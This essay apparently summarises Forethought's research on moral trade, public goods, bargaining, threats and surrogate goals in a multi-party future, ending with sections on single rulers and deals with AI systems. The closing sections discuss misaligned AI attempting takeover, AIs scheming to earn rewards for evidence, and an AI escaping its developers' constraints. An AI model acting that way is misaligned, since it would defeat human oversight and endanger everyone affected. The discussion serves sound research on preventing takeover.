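Larger groups make any one signature less likely to matter, but they also make success more valuable. By Forethought's equation, such a contract would have about an 81% chance of success among the million galaxy owners. With 100 million people, the chance is 99% if the weight is 0.1%. If the weight is 0.001%, the contract almost always fails, even though each signatory would pay one dollar for something worth $900 to them. Forethought gives the chance of success in this last case as 0.001%, but its equation yields about 0.1%.

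So a group can be large enough to gain from a deal but still far too small to agree on one. If the weight is one in a million, a million people are enough to break even. By the same equation, a contract that needed 90% of the group to sign would have a 50% chance of success only if the group had about 175 billion people.

The contract could instead name the 900 people who must sign. Each would then be essential, so nobody on the list could gain by refusing. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) similarly report that when a public good is all-or-nothing, there are stable outcomes in which people voluntarily fund it efficiently. But the contract would again fail if anyone on the list refused, and everyone would prefer to be among the 100 people left off it.

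Smaller contracts would limit the damage from a refusal. In the galaxy example, 2,000 people are enough to double what each member would otherwise get, so the population could split into groups of that size. But if someone refused, the other 1,999 would still gain by signing a new contract without them. Everyone could foresee this, so each would again be tempted to refuse.

*Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation in the provision of non-excludable public goods* (Saijo and Yamato, 2010) proves that the problem is not limited to assurance contracts. In one example, two people with incomes of 3 and 4 can join a scheme that charges each according to how much they value a public good. If both join, the poorer person pays 2 and the richer pays 3, for a total of 5. If the poorer person stays out, they keep their whole income and still benefit from the 3 that the other pays.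 Their satisfaction is about 5.2 if they stay out and 4.2 if they join. The richer person also does slightly better by staying out, with 6.1 instead of 5.8.

Saijo and Yamato show that across a wide enough range of preferences, no scheme that meets a few mild conditions can always give everyone a reason to take part. They also find that the problem worsens as the group grows. For one common type of preference, in a group of two, the person who would contribute least has reason to stay out of the scheme if they give their private good more than half of the total weight. That threshold falls to about 3% in a group of ten and about 0.01% in a group of 1,000.

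Voluntary schemes can still achieve something. In the two-person example, if only the poorer person stays out, the other still spends 3 on the public good. Furusawa and Konishi (2010), in *Contributing or Free-Riding?*, find that in their model there is always some arrangement of contributors that free-riding does not undo, though it usually provides less of the good than would be best for everyone. Saijo and Yamato's proof also assumes that preferences aren't perfectly linear, so it does not directly cover the galaxy owners.

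Forethought looked at other voluntary schemes and found similar problems. Some contracts pay signatories a small sum if the deal fails, but this gives people no reason to sign if they expect the deal to succeed without them. Quadratic funding encourages donations by matching them, but someone has to provide the matching money. Schemes with many rounds, in which people can see who paid earlier, might work, but Forethought has studied them less.

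Advanced AI could make it easier to know who would accept a deal, so a contract that required everyone to sign might be less likely to fail. But AI could also create new ways to free-ride. A person who expected such a contract might alter their own mind so that they no longer cared about the shared good. The contract's designer would then leave them out, and they would get what they originally wanted without paying. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to fund the good. The designer could promise in advance to include everyone who had ever cared about it, but people might rush to change their values first.

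### Taxes

Governments already pay for many shared goods by forcing everyone to contribute, and Forethought thinks this is still the best approach. Forethought would spread power widely but keep one government, or a fairly small number of them, that can tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for. This counts against futures in which individuals fully control their own resources, or in which millions of independent states have no way to make one another contribute. Forethought is less hopeful about social pressure, which probably works best in communities of at most a few thousand people and may not direct their money to the right things.

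Foreign aid shows what can go wrong when no government can tax everyone. Christiano supposes that people in rich countries care equally about themselves, their own country and the world. Each country acting alone might then spend only about 10% of its redistribution budget abroad, though everyone would prefer a joint commitment to spend 50%. Rich countries have a common aid target of 0.7% of national income, but nothing enforces it and few meet it. Weak enforcement may not fully explain this. Countries have put far more effort into agreements on trade and weapons, so perhaps their citizens don't care much about poverty abroad.

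The main objection to taxes is that they also take money from people who don't want what the government buys. Suppose 600,000 of the million galaxy owners get 0.001 units of value for each galaxy spent on a shared good, and the other 400,000 get none. If a government takes every galaxy and spends it on this good, each person in the majority gets 1,000 units, while each person in the minority goes from 1 unit to 0. If the majority could instead agree to spend only their own galaxies on it, each of them would get 600 units, and the minority would keep their galaxies.

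The government could exempt anyone who didn't value the good, but then everyone would have a reason to claim they didn't. Christiano accepts that purely selfish people would lose a little from redistribution and isn't greatly troubled by it. The losses of people with moral aims of their own are harder to dismiss, since the tax might take everything they had meant to spend on those aims.

The minority might think the shared good is actively bad. If each of them considered it as bad as the majority considered it good, the tax would leave them at −1,000. The voluntary deal would still leave them at −599, because they would keep their own galaxies but 600,000 others would be put to a use they hated. A voluntary scheme would therefore remove the coercion but only part of the harm. Forethought expects such cases to be the exception, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

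### How much people have to agree on

Moral public goods require values to partly overlap. If everyone fully converged, they would fund the same things without a deal. If their values had nothing in common, m would be zero, and so would N × m, however many people took part. This mechanism would recover nothing, though people could still make other kinds of moral trade.

A smaller group whose members share an aim can make its own deal, and sometimes they will prefer that to a deal with everyone. Shared aims could range from societies that preserve one nation's culture, to societies of human-like minds, to whatever is best according to the true moral theory, if there is one. Forethought imagines a nationalist who gives a weight of 0.01 to the good of their nation and 0.0001 to a good that all 10 billion people share. A deal with a billion fellow nationalists multiplies the value of this person's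 spending by 10 million, compared with only 1 million for a deal with the whole world, so the nationalist would choose the smaller group.

The free-parameters argument applies here too, because people who all want to fund happy civilisations might disagree about which kind is best. If each person valued the version they agreed on only a hundredth as much as their own, as in Greenblatt's guess about good experiences, m would drop from 0.001 to 0.00001 in the galaxy example. The million owners would still gain, but tenfold instead of a thousandfold, and the deal would need at least 100,000 people instead of 1,000.

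People might also agree to fund the wrong thing. Forethought mentions nature reserves covering large parts of space, which it would consider worthless, and excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which it would consider bad. Someone who shared that judgement would prefer the owners to spend their galaxies on themselves, since private pleasures are worth at least a little. If moral realism is true, many people might put some weight on whatever is truly best, which would make it a natural candidate for joint funding. But humans making a deal could still favour minds like their own, even if other kinds of mind could have much better lives with the same resources.

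## Bargaining power, voting rules and threats

People who could all gain from a deal still have to agree on how to divide the gain. When two parties share out the universe, many divisions may be better for both than no deal, and each party will prefer a different one. The result depends largely on what each party would have without a deal. A party that would do well anyway can walk away, so the other has to offer it more.

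### How a bargain divides the gains

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) proposed a rule for two parties. For each possible deal, they multiply the amounts each would gain over its fallback, then choose the deal with the largest product. The product is zero if one side gets the whole gain.

In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter their possessions. Bill owns five things worth 12 to him in total, and Jack owns four things worth 6 to him. Nash's rule selects the trade that maximizes the product of their gains. Here, Bill should give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's possessions are then worth 24 to him and Jack's are worth 11 to him, so their gains are 12 and 5, and the product is 60.

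Nobody has to compare Bill's satisfaction with Jack's to apply this rule. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would double the product for every deal, so the same deal would still have the highest product. This makes the rule useful for moral trade, because a gain of 0.1 on one moral view has no obvious equivalent on another.

Nash derived the rule from a few assumptions. The parties never settle for a deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are exactly alike, they gain equally. Their choice stays the same if some of the deals they turned down become impossible. He also assumed that both parties are rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences.

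Suppose there are 10 galaxies near Earth and 90 far away. Party A values only the near ones, while party B values all 100 equally. If they don't reach a deal, they fight and the winner takes everything. Each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.5 to each, on a scale where getting everything is worth 1. Nash's rule then gives A all the near galaxies and B all the distant ones, which is worth 1 to A and 0.9 to B.

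Now suppose A has only a one-in-ten chance of winning, so the fallbacks are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Nash's rule gives A the equivalent of 5.5 near galaxies and B everything else, so A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.945. Both still do better than they would by fighting. But B now gets 4.5 near galaxies. These add only 0.045 to B's score and would have added 0.45 to A's.

In this example, A gets all ten near galaxies if its chance of winning is above about 18%. Below that, A's score is 5.5 times its chance of winning. With a 1% chance, A would score only 0.055, even though B could give A everything it wants by lowering its own score by 0.1. Bargaining makes a weak party much better off than fighting, but can still leave it with very little.

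Other rules can divide the gains differently. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived one from a different set of assumptions. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other side gained nothing. In the evenly matched contest, A could gain at most 0.5 and B at most 0.45. Each gets nine-tenths of its maximum, so A ends up with 9.5 near galaxies, and the scores are 0.95 and 0.905. When A has a one-in-ten chance of winning, the two rules give the same result. The choice of rule matters much less in this example than the balance of power.

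Tomasik applies Nash's rule to a version of his race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 80 to the ecologists and 20 to the welfarists. With the range of compromises he assumes, the rule gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34.

A party can also improve its position by having something useful to offer. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants only paperclips and another, half as powerful, that wants only staples. The staple faction's power alone would get it a third of the resources, but it might know how to make staples that hold paperclips inside, and could offer to make them in return for a larger share. If these staples yield half as many paperclips as the paperclip faction could make from the same resources, Nash's rule gives each faction half the resources. The staple faction's score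 rises from 0.33 to 0.5, and the paperclip faction's from 0.67 to 0.75.

Bargaining is more complicated with many parties, because some might do better by leaving the larger group and making their own deal. Tomasik points to three rival rules for such cases, which can divide the gains differently. He doesn't know which one future parties would settle on, though one might come to seem the obvious choice.

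### Majority rule

A vote can leave a minority worse off than a fight would. Suppose 51% of people share B's values, 49% share A's, and a simple majority decides how to use all 100 galaxies. B's supporters can vote to take everything, and would then score the future 1 while A's supporters would score it 0. A's supporters couldn't bargain for the near galaxies because they would have nothing to offer.

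The same people would get a very different result if their fallback were to draw one ballot at random and let that voter decide. A's supporters would then have a 49% chance of getting their way, so Nash's rule would give them all the near galaxies. B's supporters would still rate the future at 0.9. So a minority needs some resources or rights that the majority can't vote away.

A majority could also ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly. Forethought compares this to most rich countries' treatment of MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Most people place little value on these drugs, but some value them a great deal, and the harm to society is arguably small.

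Suppose a ban on creating a certain kind of mind would raise the majority's score from 0.90 to 0.91 and lower the minority's from 0.50 to 0.05. The majority would vote for the ban. If the minority owned galaxies, it could offer the majority some of their resources in exchange for allowing these minds, and any offer worth more than 0.01 to the majority would be enough. But the majority would have no reason to accept the offer if it could take the galaxies through taxation.

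The taxes that would fund moral public goods carry the same danger. A constitution could cap taxes, but a low cap would also leave less money for the shared goods that nearly everyone wants.

People may also vote to show loyalty to their group, without thinking much about the future their vote would produce. Forethought points out that a procedure designed to give people what they want can lead to a very different result from one designed to combine their best guesses about what is right. Suppose 60% of people think bliss matters most and 40% think wisdom does. The first procedure might divide the galaxies between the two groups or look for a hybrid good, while the second might treat the vote as evidence that bliss matters most and devote every galaxy to it.

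The second procedure makes sense if moral questions have correct answers and voters are likely to find them. If people disagree because no such answers exist, the majority's opinion gives the minority no reason to change its mind, and a procedure that divides resources is more suitable.

### Bargaining before or after people grow rich

The timing of a bargain can matter as much as the rule. Forethought warns that people who are easy to satisfy now may want more once they are rich.

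Suppose A would score a future 0.9 if A got only the Milky Way, and each of 100 distant galaxies would add 0.001. B values all 101 galaxies equally. If they bargain early, when each would otherwise have an even chance of winning everything, Nash's rule gives A the Milky Way and B all the distant galaxies. A scores this outcome 0.9 and B scores it 0.99.

Now suppose they wait until A has safely settled the Milky Way, so that only the distant galaxies are in dispute. Both now value these linearly, and each has an even chance of winning them all, so neither would accept fewer than 50. Waiting raises A's score only slightly, to 0.95, while B loses half of what it values and its score falls to about 0.5.

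People with linear values therefore have a reason to bargain early, even if everyone is certain who will end up with the most power. Others might also agree more readily now, because nobody yet knows what they would value on reflection. Forethought suggests that people might be willing to follow the results of a widely accepted process of reflection, but only if they commit before they learn where their own reflection leads.

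However, if A later realised that its values were linear, it would have given up 100 of 101 galaxies for a home it no longer considered special.

### How threats change a bargain

Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other without its consent. A threat is a commitment to make things worse by another party's values unless that party gives something up, so it breaks this condition.

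Forethought gives an example in which Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she would use for something he considers worthless. Whether Bob lets the animals suffer or hands over the resources, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. After a moral trade, by contrast, both sides think the other's involvement has made things better.

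Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, argues that a threat is meant to change the conditions under which someone else makes a decision. An offer changes them too, but it does so by adding an option that the other person can turn down without losing anything, whereas a threat makes refusing worse than it would otherwise have been.

Moral trades and threats are hard to tell apart because one side may not know what the other would have done without the deal, which is the problem of counterfactual trust. If Alice was going to open a cruel farm anyway, Bob can make a moral trade by paying her not to. If she planned the farm only so that he would pay her to give it up, she is making a threat. She can do this without wanting anyone to suffer, unlike the sadists and destroyers who might hold power in a plural future.

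A party could also threaten to withhold something good. For example, the staple faction could threaten not to put paperclips inside its staples. Forethought worries less about this kind of threat, because causing a specific harm usually puts more pressure on the victim for the same sacrifice by the threatener.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* includes a simple case that helps explain when threats work. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

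Once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost Alice money and gain her nothing, so he has reason to pay only if he thinks she might press it anyway. If he thinks the chance is above 10%, his expected loss from refusing is more than $1,000, and he is better off paying.

Suppose Alice can bind herself to press the button if Bob refuses to pay. The threat is worth making if she thinks the chance that he will pay is more than one in three. At even odds, Alice gains an average of $250 and Bob loses an average of $5,500. So a threatener who cares only about her own gain might accept a high risk of having to carry out the threat.

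In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to include threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree, and these commitments determine the fallback. Without the button, Alice and Bob would each keep $10,000 and have nothing to bargain over. If Alice commits to pressing it, the fallback is $9,500 for her and nothing for Bob. An agreement would save them $10,500, which Nash's rule divides equally. Bob would therefore pay Alice $4,750, far more than she asked for in the original example, and she would never have to press the button.

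This theory assumes that people carry out their threats when talks fail, but it is not obvious why they would in a single encounter. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is then much less of a problem. Groups that shared the universe for billions of years would be in a similar position, so their threats might be quite believable.

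Threats can require especially little sacrifice from people who are easy to satisfy. In the example with 10 near and 90 distant galaxies, A had a one-in-ten chance of winning a fight. Suppose A commits to using the distant galaxies, if it wins, for something that B considers as bad as the best use is good. A has no other use for them, so its fallback stays at 0.1, while B's falls from 0.9 to 0.81. Under Nash's rule, A now gets all ten near galaxies instead of 5.5, and B's score drops from 0.945 to 0.9.

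B could make a similar threat about the near galaxies, but it values those itself. In this example, the harm to B would exactly cancel the advantage, so it would not get any galaxies back. People like A are good trading partners because they are indifferent to distant galaxies, but this indifference also lets them threaten to misuse those galaxies without losing anything they value.

### How much harm carried-out threats could do

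A threat that works never has to be carried out, but some threats will fail. The victim might not believe the threat, or might refuse on principle. Two parties might also commit to demands that can't both be met. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, warns that the ability to make binding commitments could lead to this. For example, two AI systems can't reach a deal if each makes a binding commitment to accept no less than 60% of the resources. The same ability could help them cooperate, since each could promise to do its part if the other has made the same promise.

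Even a small number of carried-out threats could cancel what people gain from trade. Suppose a plural future would score 0.5 without threats, and harms weigh ten times as much as goods, so that the worst use of a galaxy takes away ten times as much value as the best use adds. If people spend a fraction t of all resources on carrying out threats in the worst possible way, and use the rest as well as before, the score is:

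0.5 × (1 − t) − 10t

This equals zero when t is 0.5/10.5, or about 4.8%. The future is then no better than extinction, although more than 95% of its resources do as much good as they would have done without threats. A smaller t would cancel the gains from trade. If the future would have scored 0.3 without trade or threats, those gains would be gone once 1.9% of resources were used to carry out threats.

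The break-even point depends heavily on how much harms weigh relative to goods. If they weigh the same, people would have to devote a third of all resources to threats to bring the score to zero. If harms weigh 100 times as much, 0.5% is enough. Forethought suggests that harms could weigh more because some moral views give them more weight, or because some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than equally important good ones.

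For someone with linear values, a small chance of a very destructive conflict is as bad as a steady series of smaller ones. If harms weigh ten times as much as goods, a one-in-21 chance that people use everything to carry out threats would also bring the expected score to zero.

Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Forethought points out that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others. They might then lose most of their resources to less scrupulous people and have little left to trade.

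Nobody knows how much of the future's resources people would spend on threats, so 4.8% is a threshold, not a forecast. Forethought has not looked into threats in depth, and it notes that little has been written about them publicly, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said that the series left out futures worse than extinction to keep its argument focused, and that he and MacAskill don't consider such futures very unlikely.

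### Which moral views are most vulnerable

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether bargaining and trade would lead to a mostly great future (one that scores above 0.5). Their answer depends on the moral view and on whether people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats.

| Moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody carries out threats |
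|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit; subtract harms from goods first; harms don't weigh much more | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but harms weigh much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit; total goods and harms separately; harms have a limit at least as large | Unlikely, and no better than extinction | Likely |
| The same, but harms have no limit or a much larger one | Unlikely, and probably worse than extinction | Likely |
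| Value has no upper limit; harms don't weigh much more | Uncertain, but unlikely unless the view is unusually resource-compatible with others | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| Value has no upper limit; harms weigh much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Suppose people use 1% of all stars to carry out threats and the other 99% to do good. Suppose also that someone weighs good and bad equally and gives one star system of utopia nearly the maximum score of 1. If they subtract the bad from the good before scoring, this future also scores close to 1. If they score the good and the bad separately, with limits equally far from zero, the two scores cancel out.

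The most optimistic row in the table depends on subtracting first, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the less natural method. If they are right, most people with satiable values should be very worried about threats, although these people otherwise have the most to gain from a plural future.

For most linear views, preventing threats would not be enough to make the score high, but it could keep a low score from turning negative.

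Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent threats from being carried out, even if this requires sacrifices, because most of the views it considers are sensitive to them. It also concludes that people should make sure easily satisfied views are satisfied, since this would take only a small fraction of all resources.

### Laws and refusals

Laws already prohibit extortion and blackmail, and courts can often cancel contracts signed under duress. But these laws mostly deal with harm to the victim. If Alice threatens Bob that she will expand a legal but cruel farm, a court might not recognise the expansion as harm to him.

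Forethought suspects that it may be very hard to draw a legal line that reliably excludes such threats, since no legal system has done so yet. The parties might also reject a law against threats, or later abandon it, if some of them expected to profit from making threats.

A simpler law could ban the worst uses of resources for everyone, whatever their reasons. Courts would not have to decide whether Alice planned her farm to extort money. But people would have to agree on what to ban, and some groups might value things that others consider terrible. The law would also need to cover every settled galaxy, including those that are hard to monitor.

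Potential victims could instead commit to never giving in. If Alice knows that Bob will never give in, she has nothing to gain by threatening him. But he has to convince her before she commits to carrying out the threat. If both commit irrevocably, she will carry it out. Baumann adds in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that threateners might punish people for adopting such a policy, to discourage others from doing the same.

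### Giving threats a harmless target

Baumann's main proposal is that people adopt a surrogate goal, an additional goal meant to make others threaten it instead of the things they really care about. In his example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her. She changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. If he carries out the threat, he wastes some platinum, but Alice survives.

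If surrogate goals worked perfectly, they could prevent nearly all the harm in the break-even example. If people still spent 4.8% of resources on carrying out threats, but only to produce harmless objects, the future would score about 0.48 instead of 0. If half the threats still hit their original targets, it would score about 0.24.

Most people can't change their values like this, so Baumann mainly has advanced AI systems in mind. An AI system that managed someone's resources might need protection, because others could try to extort it by threatening whatever its owner cares about. Its developers could give it a surrogate goal from the beginning.

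The surrogate goal must not distract the AI from its other goals, so it should concern something that almost never happens by chance. It should also be unrelated to the original goal, because if Alice chose to care about preventing murder in general, Bob could threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill her.

Bob might still threaten both to kill Alice and to make the sphere, to put more pressure on her. Baumann suggests that she could care more about the sphere the larger it is. Bob could then increase the pressure by threatening to make a larger sphere, and would have less reason to threaten her life as well.

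Bob also has to believe that Alice has changed. If he thinks she is bluffing, he will threaten her life as before. Once she has adopted the surrogate goal, she has a reason to hide it, because she now doesn't want anyone to make the sphere. So it may be easier for her to announce the change before she makes it. AI systems might be able to prove what their goals are, for example by letting others run accurate simulations of them.

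The hardest condition to meet may be that the new target is exactly as attractive to threaten as the old one. If making the platinum sphere is harder than attempting to kill Alice, Bob will prefer to threaten her life. He might also punish her for making herself a less profitable target. If making the sphere is easier, more people will threaten her and she will lose more resources. The relative difficulty could change over time, since new mining technology might make platinum much cheaper. As Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the two sides will usually not know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other side.

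Surrogate goals are even harder to use when many people want to prevent the same harm. If Bob threatens Alice's life, he puts pressure on her whole family. If each relative has a different surrogate goal, threatening any one of those goals would not put the same pressure on all of them, so Bob might go back to threatening Alice's life. The relatives could agree on one surrogate goal, but each would be tempted to choose a rarer one that fewer people would threaten. A plural future would have far more parties than one family, and their values would overlap in complicated ways.

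Now that Alice cares about the sphere, she might also be tempted to protect it by adopting another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about it. Baumann thinks she would have to commit to keeping her new values, though it isn't clear how she could do this without also preventing changes she would later have good reason to make.

Surrogate goals are one example of a broader approach called "safe Pareto improvements". According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld first proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and later developed the broader, more rigorous approach with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer.

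A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however the bargaining would have turned out. Suppose Alice and Bob each send an AI delegate to negotiate. They could tell the delegates to bargain as they otherwise would, but to carry out any threat only symbolically. If the delegates would have reached a deal, they reach the same deal. If they would have failed and Alice's delegate would have carried out a threat against Bob, Bob avoids the harm and Alice keeps the resources she would have used to cause it. Neither needs to predict the outcome to know that the change won't leave them worse off.

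Alice and Bob can accept this even if their values differ, as long as each prefers a symbolic outcome to a destructive one. Most people would, unless they wanted the harm for its own sake. The delegates must also take the symbolic threat as seriously as the real one, and both sides must be able to check that they do. If Alice suspects that Bob's delegate will ignore symbolic threats, she will insist on real ones.

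Neither approach stops people from profiting from threats. If Bob would have given Alice half his galaxies to protect his life, he should give her the same number to prevent the sphere, or she would have a reason to threaten his life instead. Baumann accepts this and thinks other measures would be needed to stop extortion itself. Without them, the parties most willing to make threats could still end up with most of the universe.

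## Whether a single ruler could get the same gains, and how the comparison changes

A single ruler with secure control would face no threats from rivals but would also have nobody to trade with, so the gains from bargaining would disappear. How much the world loses in a takeover therefore depends on whether the ruler could get those gains some other way.

### What autocracy gives up

MacAskill gives three reasons to expect a global autocrat to produce a worse future than shared power would. The struggle to become dictator favours manipulative and sadistic people. Concentrated power removes some of the ways moral views improve, such as having to defend them in public. The autocrat also has no one to trade with, which matters a great deal if most people won't converge on the best moral views.

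Forethought illustrates trade with a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he can get most of the coins because their owners would rather have his money. If one other person owned all the coins and all the money, the collector would still want the coins but have nothing to offer for them. After a takeover, everyone except the ruler likewise has nothing to offer for what they want.

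The future might score close to 1 by a single ruler's own values, since the ruler would already control everything and have nothing to gain from trade. People in a plural future share resources because each wants something that others control, but a single ruler would need some other reason to spend resources on values they don't hold.

A reader on a forum doubted MacAskill's first two reasons. Someone who took over with the help of AI might need more technical foresight and less appetite for domination than past dictators, so their values might be no worse than average. The reader also expected AI-optimised persuasion to replace human debate even if nobody seized power. In a competitive world that change could derail moral progress, whereas a wise enough ruler could deliberately set up new ways to improve moral views.

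The objection is a good reason not to assume that many powerholders will reason well together. But it depends on the ruler being wise. An unwise ruler would have the same persuasive AI systems, and nobody else would have the power to object. People who want to keep power divided can also try to make competition less frantic. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. This approach helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

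Even if the reader is right about moral progress, the argument from trade still holds. If people's values do not converge on reflection, a ruler who reflects very well still arrives at their own reflective values, and everyone else still has nothing to bargain with.

### Dividing resources among values the ruler might hold

A ruler might be unsure what they would value on reflection and hedge by giving something to each possibility. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a way to do this that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested. A person uncertain about morality imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks the theory is to be true. The delegates bargain, trade votes and propose compromises, and the person does what the parliament decides.

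In one of their examples, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against eating pork. The pie is the largest party's first choice, but Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win because the other delegates strongly oppose the pie, some strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly opposes the curry.

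This result depends on the voting rule. Under a simple majority, one theory's delegates could ignore the rest if they held 51% of the votes. Newberry and Ord prefer a lottery in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, so that even a large party has reason to bargain with a small one. They suggest that the delegates should believe the lottery is real, but that the option with the most votes should actually win. This keeps the incentive to compromise without the risk that the person acts on a theory they find very implausible.

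*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses Nash's rule instead of a vote, and weights each theory by the person's credence in it. Suppose each of two theories scores its own favourite option at 1, a compromise at 0.7, and both the other theory's favourite and the fallback at 0. The rule then selects the compromise whenever the person's credence in each theory is between 30% and 70%. If one theory has only 10% credence, the rule in effect puts a third of the resources into the compromise and the rest into the other theory's favourite. The less likely theory scores this mix at 0.23, and the more likely one scores it at 0.9.

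The main rival to bargaining is to put the theories on a common scale and choose the option with the highest expected moral value. If both theories' scores run from 0 to 1, this approach also selects the compromise when credence in each theory is between 30% and 70%. But a theory with only 10% credence gets nothing. So a ruler's choice of method matters most to the views the ruler finds least convincing. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of the rival approach. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the question open.

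*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) considers a version in which each theory receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to credence, and the theories then bargain. A ruler who did this could imitate much of a plural future. Suppose a ruler gives 60% credence to a view that can be fully satisfied with one galaxy, 39% to a linear view, and 1% to a second linear view with an incompatible goal. If every view gets nothing when bargaining fails, the weighted form of Nash's rule gives the Milky Way to the first view and divides the distant galaxies between the other two in the ratio 39 to 1. Someone who holds the second linear view would score this future at about 0.025 rather than 0.01, because the first view has no use for most of its share.

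The ruler would have to make the whole decision at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that their rule can miss good compromises when a person settles two questions separately. If the ruler decided which view should get each galaxy one at a time, the ruler could not give one view the Milky Way in exchange for giving the others distant galaxies.

Hedging also has deeper limits. A view gets a share only if the ruler thinks it might be right, so values that the ruler has never considered, or finds absurd, get nothing. The ruler can dissolve the parliament at any time, and also chooses the fallback, which is what happens if the views fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no obvious fact about what the fallback would be for theories inside one person's head, whereas someone in a plural future can refuse an offer and keep their own galaxies.

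Hedging may also be temporary. If there are no moral truths, uncertainty about values is largely uncertainty about where one's own reflection will lead. A ruler with superintelligent advisers could find out where it leads, and would then have little reason to keep funding any other values.

Human rulers are probably more likely than AI rulers to recover some of the gains this way. Many people are unsure what matters, and the views they take seriously are mostly views that other humans hold. An AI that had learned from human moral writing might be similarly unsure. A misaligned AI with one definite goal would not be, and an AI that was uncertain about its goals might be choosing among goals that no human shares.

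### Keeping promises made before taking power

A future ruler might make promises while other people still have something to offer, and later keep those promises. For example, a country with a lead in AI could promise to share power and respect other countries' sovereignty. Forethought thinks China might let the United States handle the most dangerous stage of AI development alone in return for such a promise, if both countries could check compliance by tracking computer chips and AI researchers. Forethought argues that the leader would benefit too, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. But a leader whose values are linear in resources would be indifferent between the two.

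People could also make deals with AI systems. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the case for offering a misaligned AI money or computing power in return for honest work or evidence of its own misalignment. An AI capable of attempting a takeover, but not sure to succeed, might prefer a guaranteed payment. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that powerless agents with no way to cooperate have no option but to try to take power. He would let AI systems, conscious or not, own property and sign contracts as corporations do.

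How much humans gain from a deal in which an AI agrees not to attempt a takeover depends on what the AI wants. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over, and that a plural future with trade would score 0.5 by some person's linear values. The risk of takeover lowers the expected score to 0.45. If the AI also has linear values and gets nothing if it fails, it would want at least a tenth of all resources in return for not trying. Giving the AI that share would leave the person with about 0.45, the same as without a deal. If the AI would be content with one star system, people could give it that, avoid the risk, and keep almost all of the 0.5.

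The AI would have to believe the offer. Developers often put AI systems in invented situations to see how they behave, and they have an obvious motive to invent a deal that gets a system to reveal its misalignment. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that AI companies adopt formal honesty policies, according to Transformer. Companies would mark genuine offers with a credible tag and compensate systems they had deceived for safety tests.

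Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish tested whether a small deal would stop Claude 3 Opus, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, from lying to them. They gave it a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal over 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate the money. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objections to Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models at Anthropic. The result is encouraging evidence that models respond to being given a way to object, but it is only weak evidence about whether payment could dissuade a system that might otherwise take over.

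It is also unclear who would be making the promise. One running copy of a model might agree to something that other copies do not consider binding. Deals could also encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. An AI that expected $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might scheme more and save the evidence.

Most of these proposals aim to prevent a takeover. If one happens anyway, those who lose power benefit from an earlier deal only if the winner keeps it, and by then no court or army can force the winner to do so. Past rulers needed soldiers and officials, who could desert a leader who cheated them. A ruler whose AI systems did all of their work could break promises even to close supporters.

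A human who seized power illegally would already have shown little respect for rules. An AI might be more trustworthy in one respect, because engineers could perhaps build it so that it verifiably kept certain commitments. But a system that took over against its developers' wishes would probably have escaped some of the constraints they meant to impose, so they would have little reason to count on the rest.

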